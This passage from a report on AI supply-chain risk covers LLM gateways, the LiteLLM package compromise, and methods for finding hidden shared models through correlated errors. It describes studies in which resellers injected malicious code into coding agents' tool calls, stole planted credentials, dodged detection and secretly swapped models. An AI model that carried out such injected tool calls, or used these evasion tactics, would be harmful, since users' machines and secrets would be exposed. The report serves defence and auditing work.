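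### Four kinds of gateway

Some organisations run gateway software on their own machines, such as BerriAI's LiteLLM, a popular open-source program. Cloud companies offer gateways, such as Amazon's Bedrock, to the models they sell. OpenRouter is a hosted marketplace that takes customers' payments and passes their requests to many providers. Informal resellers sell or give away access to well-known models through online shops and chat groups. They are most common where direct access is restricted or expensive, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an article on the risks of gateways.

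| Kind of gateway | Who runs it | What two products share if both use it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-run software | Each vendor or buyer | The code, but not the machines or the keys |
| Cloud company's gateway | The cloud company | The cloud company's service and perhaps a region |
| Hosted marketplace | The marketplace | The service and all its suppliers |
| Informal reseller | A seller who may be anonymous | The reseller and everyone it buys from |

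If two vendors each run their own copy of LiteLLM, a crash at one doesn't affect the other, but a tampered release can reach both. If both vendors use OpenRouter, one outage can stop both products.

Resellers may buy from one another. In one example from the article, a developer buys access from a seller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The seller gets it from a larger reseller, who uses OpenRouter. OpenRouter then passes the request to the company running the model. All four can read the request, but the developer knows only the Taobao seller. Two resellers with different names and prices could be selling access to the same account.

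### When a gateway improves reliability

Let A be the fraction of the time that each of two providers is working, and A_g the same fraction for the gateway. The service works when the gateway and at least one provider are both working:

availability = A_g × (1 − (1 − A)²)

If each provider's availability, A, is 99.5%, at least one of two providers is working 99.9975% of the time. Connecting through a gateway is therefore more reliable than connecting directly to one provider if the gateway's own availability, A_g, is above 99.5% ÷ 99.9975%, or about 99.5025%. That allows the gateway 43.6 hours of downtime a year, slightly less than a single provider's 43.8 hours.

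| Gateway's own uptime | Gateway downtime per year | Total downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 43.8 hours | 44.0 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 9.0 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 100% | none | 13 minutes |

Most competently run gateways should have less downtime than a single connection to one provider. But the gateway's own failures cause most of the remaining downtime, so its uptime record matters more than the number of providers behind it. Adding a third provider to a gateway with 99.9% uptime would prevent only about 13 minutes of downtime a year.

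The formula assumes that the two providers fail independently and that the gateway always switches successfully. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from causes they share, the gateway can be down for only about 39 hours a year before a direct connection does better. If instead half of the switches fail, the limit drops to about 22 hours, and a 99.9% gateway leaves its customers with about 31 hours of downtime a year rather than nine.

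When a gateway moves thousands of customers to a second provider at once, the surge of requests is more likely to overwhelm that provider. A gateway that only checks whether an answer arrived may also fail to detect a problem at the first provider if that provider is quickly returning nonsense. If the gateway runs in the same cloud region as one of the providers, a fault there can stop the gateway and cut customers off from the other provider too.

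### When the gateway itself fails

OpenRouter (2026) reported two related outages in February 2026. Some users got errors from every part of its API for 38 minutes on 17 February and 35 minutes on 19 February. The fault was in a third-party cache, which stores frequently used data for quick access. Users affected by both outages lost 73 minutes of service in three days, more than five times the 13 minutes a year that two independent providers would both be down.

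On another occasion, OpenRouter's database was down for about 45 minutes. Chris, who works at OpenRouter, explained in an online discussion that the API went down because the service couldn't look up its users or their credit. If a hosted gateway's login or billing system fails, users can therefore lose access to every model it offers.

OpenRouter can still be a reasonable choice despite these outages. Pingoru's *OpenRouter Outage History* lists seven incidents since 14 April 2026, lasting 7 hours and 13 minutes in total, and some affected only the website or video generation. Even if every incident had stopped the whole service, uptime between 14 April and the incident of 4 September would have been about 99.8%. That is well above the break-even point for replacing one direct connection, but too low for an organisation that can tolerate only minutes of downtime a year.

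Another gateway provider, Portkey, reported on 26 November 2026 that its AI gateway was not working and at first gave no cause or workaround, according to outages.live's *Portkey* (2026).

### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers used a stolen credential to upload their own two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python software. Both versions stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. Because the attackers could upload directly to PyPI, they didn't need to alter LiteLLM's source code.

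The credential leaked through a security tool. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes new versions automatically, used an open-source scanner called Trivy to look for known flaws. An intruder had broken into Trivy's development system in late February. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced the stolen credentials, but not all at once. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to make 76 of the 77 version labels of a popular Trivy component point to malicious code, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*. The scanner still produced its normal results, so users had no obvious reason to suspect it.

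In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) attribute the loss to three weaknesses. Every step of their build system ran in one shared environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. The system also fetched Trivy without specifying a version, so it got the malicious one.

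The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC. Its malicious code ran only when someone used LiteLLM as a gateway. Version 1.82.8, which followed 13 minutes later, was more dangerous because its code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine.

Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and counts 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the site and breaks down the time before and after the first user report, so its figures are probably the most reliable. The two download counts are reasonably consistent, at about 1,000 a minute for FutureSearch's period and 780 for PyPI's. Neither count measures the number of victims, because an automated system may download the same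 package many times. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check for the bad versions.

Many people could have installed LiteLLM without having heard of it, because other packages depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 such packages on PyPI, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. The attack came to light through an indirect install of this kind. Trend Micro reports that a FutureSearch researcher was testing a Cursor plug-in that installed LiteLLM, and a bug in the malicious code started so many processes that affected machines ran out of memory. Without that bug, the theft might have gone on for days or weeks.

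The malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, including OpenAI and Anthropic keys, according to The Hacker News (2026). The security company CloudSEK later obtained about 434,000 stolen files and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations that may have lost data in the attack. CloudSEK doesn't claim that attackers used credentials from all of them. The FBI warned in July that criminals could use credentials stolen in the wider campaign long after the theft.

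Mercor, the labelling firm whose breach led Meta to suspend work with it, has said that the malicious versions of LiteLLM affected it. Compromised gateway software therefore reached a supplier to several rival model providers.

### Why one breach becomes several

A gateway to five providers holds a key for each of them, so an attacker who breaks into the gateway can get all five keys. Without the gateway, the attacker might have to break into several systems.

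The harm an attacker can do with a stolen key depends on the key's permissions. The attacker can usually run up charges and may be able to read files stored in the account. Someone who controls the gateway can also copy the text of every request passing through it, to any provider, without changing anything the customer would notice.

Recovering from a gateway breach can also cause an outage. The organisation has to cancel every key the gateway held, and if it does so before replacements are ready, it loses access to all its providers within minutes.

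An organisation that runs its own gateway still faces this risk. In August 2026 LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed a flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account on a LiteLLM gateway, even an employee or contractor allowed only to ask questions, make the gateway send its provider keys to an address they chose. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that the flaw was one of 11 that a public database of Python vulnerabilities added for LiteLLM on 1 October, and that none of the 11 is recorded as affecting version 1.97.0 or later.

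### What two studies found

Some gateway operators steal from their own customers. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 services. They bought access to 28 through Taobao and other online shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They connected a coding agent to each service in an isolated test environment, let the agent carry out every tool call the service returned, and watched for signs of an attack. They also planted credentials in the requests to see whether anyone would use them.

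| Behaviour | Paid services (28) | Free services (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Two of the free services tried to avoid detection. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only when an agent was working without human approval on software in one of two programming languages. A customer who sent either a few trial requests would probably have found nothing wrong. Paid services weren't clearly safer. One of the 28 was bad, and even if they had been a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

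An honest reseller can also pass requests to a dangerous one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured gateways as decoys, and other services soon began sending them strangers' traffic. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and received 99 credentials from 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for permission, so an attacker in the same position could have taken over the users' machines.

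*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether customers of 20 paid services get the model they pay for. Each service offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the results with answers obtained directly from OpenAI and Anthropic.

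Seven of the ten cheap services and two of the other ten gave measurably different results for at least one model. A gap this large between the groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the study suggests that cheaper services are worse but doesn't establish it. A cheap service showed the largest difference, getting 41% of the Claude questions right, compared with 100% for Claude itself. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine services still differed from the official ones, and two others had begun to differ.

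Those differences don't prove that a service had swapped the model, because added instructions, old stored answers or a lower reasoning setting could also explain wrong answers. Other problems were clearer. Four services returned tool calls although the requests had forbidden them. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. On one question that OpenAI counted as 36 tokens, three services reported about 4,400. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that service had charged for the extra tokens.

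Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in 3,332 answers, which is compatible with the earlier study. If nine in every 428 services tampered with tool calls, a random group of 20 services would have about a 65% chance of containing none of them. Wu and colleagues also sent single, harmless requests without credentials, which gave an attacker little to steal.

Neither study provides much evidence about reputable gateways. Liu and colleagues named LiteLLM and OpenRouter as examples but tested neither, and most of their sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces. Wu and colleagues did not name their 20 services or choose them at random. An established company with business customers has a lot to lose if it tampers with their requests, so outages, breaches and undisclosed model changes are more realistic worries for those customers than deliberate theft.

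### When a gateway changes the model

Suppose an organisation sends each contract to Claude and to GPT through one gateway, and staff review any disagreement. If the gateway sometimes redirects Claude's requests to GPT without showing this on screen, staff will be comparing GPT with itself on those contracts. In the earlier example, two programs each failed on 5.9% of inputs, and both failed on about 2.5%. If one model answered both requests a quarter of the time and repeated its own mistakes, the joint failure rate would rise to about 3.4%.

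A gateway operator may have a good reason to switch models. AurInfer Labs, which runs an AI gateway, temporarily redirected requests for the affected GPT OSS models to an alternative model during a fault on 1 March 2026, according to Pingoru's *AurInfer Labs incident* (2026). It announced this on its status page but didn't name the alternative there. The switch was better than an error message for customers who only wanted an answer, but it could have made the results worthless for anyone using GPT OSS to check another model.

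A gateway can put any model name on a response, so the name doesn't prove which model answered. The answers themselves sometimes give better clues. In the second round of tests by Wu and colleagues, a service that charged full price for GPT-6 Astra sometimes replied that nobody had yet won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and sometimes answered the same question correctly. This suggests that some of its requests were reaching an older model.

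Tests catch crude model swaps much more reliably than subtle ones. Wu and colleagues simulated both by mixing official answers with those of cheaper models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Claude Opus 5 for a quarter of the answers, their test flagged the mixture every time. When GPT-6 Luna replaced its relative GPT-6 Astra for a quarter of the answers, the test flagged the mixture only 4% of the time, rising to 78% when Luna supplied half the answers. The researchers chose the questions partly because these models tended to get them wrong, so the test might do worse against other substitutes.

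Partial swaps are hard to detect with behavioural fingerprinting too. If a gateway redirects a quarter of requests at random, there is a 32% chance that four test answers will all come from the right model.

The simplest protection is to turn off automatic fallback for any request that is part of a comparison, so that the request fails visibly when its model is unavailable. Some requests will then go unanswered, so this suits error checking better than a service that has to keep answering. It also depends on the gateway applying the setting correctly.

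### Remedies and their costs

The most useful protection against a gateway outage is a direct connection to at least one provider. With a gateway that is up 99.9% of the time and two independent providers, a direct connection would cut expected downtime from nine hours a year to about 16 minutes, plus the time to switch. The organisation has to maintain this second connection, and it loses the gateway's logs and spending limits while using it. It should also send some real work over the direct connection every month or so, because an untested connection may have an expired key or too low a usage limit.

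The direct connection needs its own key, stored somewhere the gateway can't read. Otherwise, cancelling the gateway's keys after a breach would disable the backup too. Separate keys for each product, each with a spending cap, also limit what a thief can do and make it easier to see which key leaked, though they also mean more keys to track and replace. Where a provider offers them, credentials that expire within hours reduce the damage further.

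An organisation that runs its own gateway should pin its version, so that its systems install only a release someone has chosen. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time of the attack took the newest version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway that used pinned versions, were not affected by the attack. A proper lock file also records a checksum for each package, which shows whether anyone has altered the package since.

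PyPI also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for less than three hours, so that wait would have kept them out. As with inference engines, urgent security fixes need an exception, because the same wait would have delayed the fix for the flaw that exposed provider keys.

Agents need an extra safeguard because they may act on a tampered answer. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that let an agent download only from approved sites and install only approved packages. It stopped every simple attack in their artificial test set and blocked 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time, so agents using an untrusted gateway should still ask a person before running commands.

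Signed answers would help a customer detect changes. The provider would attach a digital signature covering the model's name, the tool call and a number unique to the request, and the customer's software would check it before acting. When Liu and colleagues published their study in April 2026, they knew of no major provider that offered this for tool calls. Signing wouldn't stop a gateway from copying secrets, and it would interfere with gateways that legitimately convert answers between formats. It might also leave the bill unverified, since a signed token count can still be wrong.

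Until providers sign their answers, customers can keep their own log of each request, the gateway's address and the answer. In Liu and colleagues' design, an entry takes about 1.3 kilobytes, so a million requests would need about 1.3 gigabytes. Investigators can use the log after an attack to work out which requests passed through a bad gateway, though it doesn't prevent the attack. Customers have to remove secrets before storing each entry, because the log itself could be stolen.

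*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes the stronger safeguard of running the gateway inside attested hardware, a sealed section of a processor that even the machine's owner can't normally look into. The hardware can prove which software it is running, and a customer could check that proof before sending any text. This is harder to arrange than any change a buyer can make alone, because the operator has to adopt the system and customers have to know which software version to trust. The proof also covers only the identity of the software, so a flaw like the one that exposed LiteLLM's provider keys would pass the check if the approved version contained it. A sealed gateway can still go down, so its customers still need a direct connection.

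## Checking the map against the models' mistakes

Vendors' answers, network traces and technical tests can all miss a shared component. An organisation can look for missed components by comparing the products' mistakes. If two seemingly unrelated products keep giving the same wrong answers, they may share a model, a base model or training data that nobody has recorded.

### Why wrong answers say more than right ones

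Two unrelated models that each answer 95% of questions correctly will agree on at least 90% of them, because each question has only one right answer. High overall agreement therefore mostly shows that both models are good. Wrong answers are more revealing because there are usually several to choose from. If two models both miss a question with four options, and each picks a wrong option at random, they will match a third of the time. A much higher rate needs an explanation.

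For this reason, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The match rate is the share of those questions on which the two models gave the same wrong answer.

### A test an organisation can run

1. Choose a few hundred questions from the organisation's own work whose answers staff can establish with certainty, such as the notice period in a particular contract. Include plenty of hard ones, because easy questions produce few errors.
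2. Put the questions to both products and to several other models for comparison, ideally including two that are known to be related. Start a new conversation for each question, turn off automatic fallback, and record the date and version.
3. Have a person mark the answers and group the wrong ones by meaning. A language model makes a poor marker here. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges accept wrong answers that match their own, which inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company.
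4. For each pair, count the questions both got wrong and calculate the match rate.
5. Compare the match rate with the rate expected by chance. For questions with k options, the simplest baseline is 1/(k − 1).
6. Investigate any pair whose match rate is far above both the baseline and the other pairs' rates.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) ran a small test of this kind, comparing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer to ten of the 15 questions they both missed, a match rate of 67%. For a baseline, Ding shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions it had missed, and the shuffled answers matched 31% of the time. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer to ten of the 14 questions they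 both missed.

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models separately, so a match rate well above chance doesn't by itself indicate a hidden supplier. The test therefore needs other models for comparison.

### False matches

Some models prefer a particular answer letter, which can make them appear to share mistakes. If two models each chose option A for 60% of their errors and split the rest evenly among the other letters, they would match about 41% of the time instead of 33%, even if they had nothing else in common. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found an extreme case in Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model that chose A in 81% of its replies.

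The remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different positions, and to compare the content of the answers instead of the letters. Ali did this with 24 models and 500 questions. At first, the strongest pattern in the models' shared successes and mistakes, apart from general skill, followed the answer letter. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions, only a weak pattern remained, mainly from two pairs of near-duplicates (Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B). Ali identified these pairs after seeing the data, but the result suggests that a careful test can pick out closely related models.

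If the answer key is wrong, two products that are both right will appear to share a mistake. All four models in Ding's comparison missed the same six questions. The key gave B for one of these, but every model answered D, so the key may be wrong. Staff should recheck the official answer to any question that every product misses. They should also check which documents the products used, since two products that use the same outdated policy document will both repeat its errors.

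### What two leaderboards showed

Kim and colleagues used the published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on the same questions. Hugging Face ran one, and Stanford University ran the other, HELM. Most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options, so the match rate expected by chance was lower there.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
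| Match rate expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average match rate | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs above the chance rate | 100% | 97.5% |
| Effect of sharing a company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of sharing an architecture | +7.6 points | not measured |
| Effect of both models being unusually accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last three rows estimate each effect with the others held constant. "Unusually accurate" means one standard deviation above the average, which makes a model more accurate than roughly five in six of the others. On HELM, two such models from different companies would be expected to match more often than two average models from the same company.

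A buyer who picks the two best models may therefore get less protection against shared errors than the buyer would expect from models made by different companies. Those two models could still make fewer shared errors than other pairs, because each makes fewer errors.

### Two models that made nearly the same mistakes

One pair of models on HELM gave the same wrong answers far more often than the rest. Google's text-unicorn, a version of its PaLM 2 model, and Palmyra X V3, from the American company Writer, both missed about 22% of the questions. On those questions, about 3,100 in all, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, differing on only about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

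The public listings gave buyers no reason to suspect a link. *HELM Lite* (2023), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists the two models under different developers. Writer advertised its Palmyra models as outperforming PaLM 2 on that leaderboard.

For comparison, two Llama models on HELM gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, and Meta had built one of them on a close relative of the other. Text-unicorn and Palmyra matched even more closely. The same model, or almost the same model, probably produced both sets of answers. Ordinary distillation seems less likely, because a student model rarely matches its teacher so closely.

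The match doesn't prove that Writer used Google's model. Both companies could have used a third model, or someone could have recorded one model's answers under both names when compiling the leaderboard. The models also date from 2023, so the match isn't evidence about the companies' current products.

The leaderboard's raw prompts and answers are public, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), so anyone can investigate further. They could check whether the two sets of answers also share odd formatting, and examine the few questions where the answers differ. A buyer would then ask Writer which model had answered.

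Writer's later disclosure, in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, describes a newer model, Palmyra X5, so even a fuller version wouldn't explain what happened with X V3. Writer states that an internally developed model generated X5's synthetic training data, but it doesn't name the public datasets or the companies that licensed data to it.

### Whether shared parts cause shared errors

This kind of check is based on the component-sharing hypothesis, which *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed and tested. The hypothesis is that if several organisations' systems share components, such as training data or a foundation model, those systems will more often fail the same people. For example, a job applicant might be rejected everywhere because every employer's screening software makes the same mistake.

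Bommasani and colleagues divided the rate at which all the systems failed the same person by the rate expected if their failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means these shared failures were no more common than expected. In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, the ratio was about 7.

Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio in the experiments. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Systems failed the same people more often when developers left the model unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they fine-tuned the whole model. The models were older and much smaller than today's, but the result is a reason to ask how heavily each vendor has retrained a shared base.

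*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains mathematically why shared data can have this effect. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual but good qualifications. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. If it contains none, every model trained on it may reject the group's members. Training more models on the same data won't help, but a sample of 3,000 would reduce the chance of missing the group to 5%. A second model trained on the same data can help with errors that come from random choices made during training.

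Models can make the same errors without sharing a component, so shared errors don't prove a hidden dependency. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models had more errors in common even after controlling for company and architecture. Accurate models mostly miss the hard questions, and Eckhardt and Lee showed earlier that hard inputs alone can make separate programs fail together. Some wrong answers are also nearly right, so good models may tend to choose them. The models may also have learned from much of the same web text.

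*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was tempting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote often failed to select it.

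### Newer evidence

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a warning sign that doesn't require questions with known answers. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, 50 times each, and used a compression program, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns, to measure how similar the models' writing was. If the program can shorten one model's answer further after processing another's, the two answers have patterns in common. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the characters in each answer and measured again, to subtract any similarity that came only from using the same characters.

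They then tested the models on ten sets of questions. On all ten, pairs whose writing patterns differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the meaning of the answers was much less useful, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

The overall rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. This is too weak to judge a particular pair of vendors, though it could help a buyer decide which pairs to test first. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

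*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports what looks like a much stronger connection. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined each error as the estimate minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

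The events had already happened, so the models might have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right and extremely confident. The average correlation on the other 414 questions was 0.78, almost the same as the 0.77 for the full set. Spiro's rule can't catch outcomes that only one or two of the models had learned.

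A larger problem is that both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked probabilities completely at random would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. Spiro's figures therefore don't show that the three models share a flaw. Averaging their forecasts would still help little, because at a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good models cuts the squared error by only about 15%, compared with two-thirds if their errors were uncorrelated.

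### How the baseline changes the result

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out that the same difficulty affects the leaderboard results. It argues that the amount of excess agreement depends on the analyst's choice of baseline and set of models. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

Kim and colleagues' baseline treated all wrong options as equally attractive. Jo and colleagues instead used a method from educational testing that also allows for difficulty:

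probability of a correct response = f(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and f is a curve that turns the result into a probability. They applied the formula to each answer option separately so that it also accounted for tempting wrong options. Most of the excess agreement on both leaderboards then disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

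This doesn't establish that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model misses a question because they all learned the same falsehood, the method classes the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the models appeared unrelated. The connection became visible only after the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

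The researchers leave the HELM result unresolved because the models in it may be too alike to reveal what they share. On Hugging Face, they found clusters that matched the models' developers and families better than their skills. They conclude that the Hugging Face models agree more than question difficulty can explain.

The six-step test is open to the same objection if an organisation uses only the simple baseline. Suppose two products both miss 40 four-option questions and give the same wrong answer to 28. The simple baseline predicts about 13 matches, so 28 looks suspicious. But suppose that, on each question, 80% of the other models that err choose the same wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two. Two unrelated models would then match 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or on about 26 of the 40 questions, so 28 matches would not be unusual. A result of 39 matches would still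 be very suspicious, because unrelated models would match that often in only about one in a million tests.

The organisation should therefore calculate both baselines, using models from as many different developers as it can for the second, and then repeat the second calculation without any models closely related to either product. If a pair stands out every time, the organisation has good reason to look for a link. If it stands out only against the simple baseline, questions with tempting wrong answers may be the whole explanation. Jo and colleagues say it is still unclear what baseline would suit free-text answers, so results are easier to interpret for questions with a short list of possible answers.

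The match between text-unicorn and Palmyra would be hard to explain by the difficulty of the questions. Even if the wrong answers were so tempting that unrelated models chose the same one on 90% of the questions they both missed, these two would have differed on about 310 of those questions instead of four.

The choice of baseline matters for finding a hidden link, but not for measuring how well one product protects against another's errors. If staff use a second product to check the first, they will miss an error that both make, whether it comes from a shared model or a confusing question. To measure this protection, the organisation needs the share of all its questions on which both products give the same wrong answer, without adjusting for difficulty.

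### Why a low match rate doesn't prove independence

Comparing mistakes can reveal a link missing from the map, but it can't prove that two products are independent. A small test may have too few joint errors to detect a link. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on six of 12 joint errors, against a baseline of 27%. That result would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it doesn't establish excess agreement or rule it out.

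The questions also may not test for the shared weakness. Two products with the same backdoor can behave differently on every ordinary question and still fail together when someone uses the trigger. Two products built on the same base model can also give different answers because their system prompts, documents or fine-tuning differ. This is one reason weight tests are stronger evidence when a vendor allows them.

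Different mistakes also don't show whether two providers could go down in the same outage. An auditor who finds no unusual match between models' mistakes should keep every documented link on the map and record only that the test revealed no new links, along with the questions, product versions and date.

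## Building the dependency map

An auditor who has worked through every layer has vendors' answers, test results, outage reports and error comparisons, some of which will conflict. The dependency map combines this evidence so that anyone can see which products a given failure would stop. For a dozen products, a spreadsheet is enough, with one row for each link, such as "product A needs model X". Separate rows let the auditor record how certain each link is, since they may know for certain which model a product uses but only suspect where it runs.

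### What each entry records

The table fills in two links from earlier sections.

| Field | Composer 2.5 needs Kimi K2.5 | Claude needs SpaceX's Memphis site |
|---|---|---|
| Component and version | Kimi K2.5 weights | Memphis computing site, as of September 2026 |
| Supplier | Moonshot | SpaceX |
| What depends on it | Cursor's Composer 2.5 | Part of Claude's service |
| Kind of failure | Shared error, compromise | Outage, withdrawal |
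| Alternatives | None | Anthropic's other hosts |
| Source of the claim | Cursor's own statements | Anthropic's rental agreement; press reports of the September failure |
| Confidence | High | High for the rental, medium for its part in the September outage |
| Date checked | 5 December 2026 | 5 December 2026 |

Without the row for alternatives, a product that can use either GPT or Claude would look like one that needs both.

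Three levels of confidence are enough for each dependency. A contract, a supplier's own confirmation or a direct test justifies "high". Two independent clues, such as matching outage times and matching explanations, justify "medium". A single behavioural fingerprint or press report justifies only "low". Ten articles that repeat one announcement count as one source. The auditor should also record searches that found nothing, because an empty cell could otherwise mean nobody looked.

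### Formats that already exist

A vendor may already keep some of this information in a software bill of materials (SBOM), for which the two common file formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from 13 other countries, sets out what an SBOM should contain: each component's name, version, producer and licence, and everything that component needs in turn, however deep the chain goes. If something is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld, so that a buyer knows whether it can press the vendor for a missing supplier's name.

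CISA also recommends listing copied code as a dependency, which would have revealed the link between SGLang and vLLM.

An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to a software bill of materials. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives the example of a speech model whose "pedigree" names the base model it was derived from. The AI section of SPDX has fields for a model's type, limitations and energy use, and *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (2025) is a guide to filling it in. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, published its own minimum list in May. It includes the models a developer used for fine-tuning or distillation, the origin of the training data and the outside services a system calls. The list is voluntary and has no separate entry for the cloud region where a model runs.

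In Stanford University's *Ecosystem Graphs*, Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023) linked 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations. They required a public source for each piece of information and used different labels for facts they couldn't find, facts that must exist but weren't public, fields they had skipped and fields that didn't apply. An auditor can reuse those labels, but the graph usually combines all sizes of a model into one entry, which is too coarse for tracing a fine-tune to its exact base model.

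Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to maintain a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Regulators use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole financial system, according to Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach*.

| Record | What it captures | What a buyer must add |
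|---|---|---|
| SBOM | Software packages, versions and the links between them | Hosted models, contracts and gateways |
| AI bill of materials | Models, their ancestors and datasets | The host that serves each request, and any alternatives |
| Ecosystem Graphs | Public links between datasets, models and applications | Private deals, exact versions and data centres |
| DORA register | Contracts with technology suppliers | Models, weights and software libraries |

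CycloneDX comes closest to what the map needs. Ecma International, which publishes it as a standard, says it can also describe services and attach evidence to a claim. None of the four was designed to record which kind of failure a link can transmit, so the buyer has to add that to every entry.

### How complete these records are

Many published SBOMs list components without showing how they connect. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, examined 78,612 SBOMs that developers had stored with public code. Of the readable ones, 52.9% had no section for dependency links, and in another 8.8% most components had no links. Nearly half of the files came from one automated project in 2022, but even with those excluded, 42.3% had no section for dependency links. SBOMs that vendors prepare for paying customers may be better.

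The tool that generated a file predicted whether it contained dependency links much better than the file's format (SPDX or CycloneDX) did. One tool for Go programs always included the section for these links, while the popular scanner Syft omitted it 58% of the time. Another 4,855 files had the section but no usable links, so a buyer who checks only that the section exists would accept them.

Other SBOM fields have gaps too. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, generated SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects with GitHub's built-in tool. None met the earlier American minimum standard, because the tool left out suppliers' names. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that every tool it tested was less than 20% accurate at identifying suppliers and licences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that Syft and Trivy produce an empty SBOM if a project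 has no lock file, which gives the exact version of each package.

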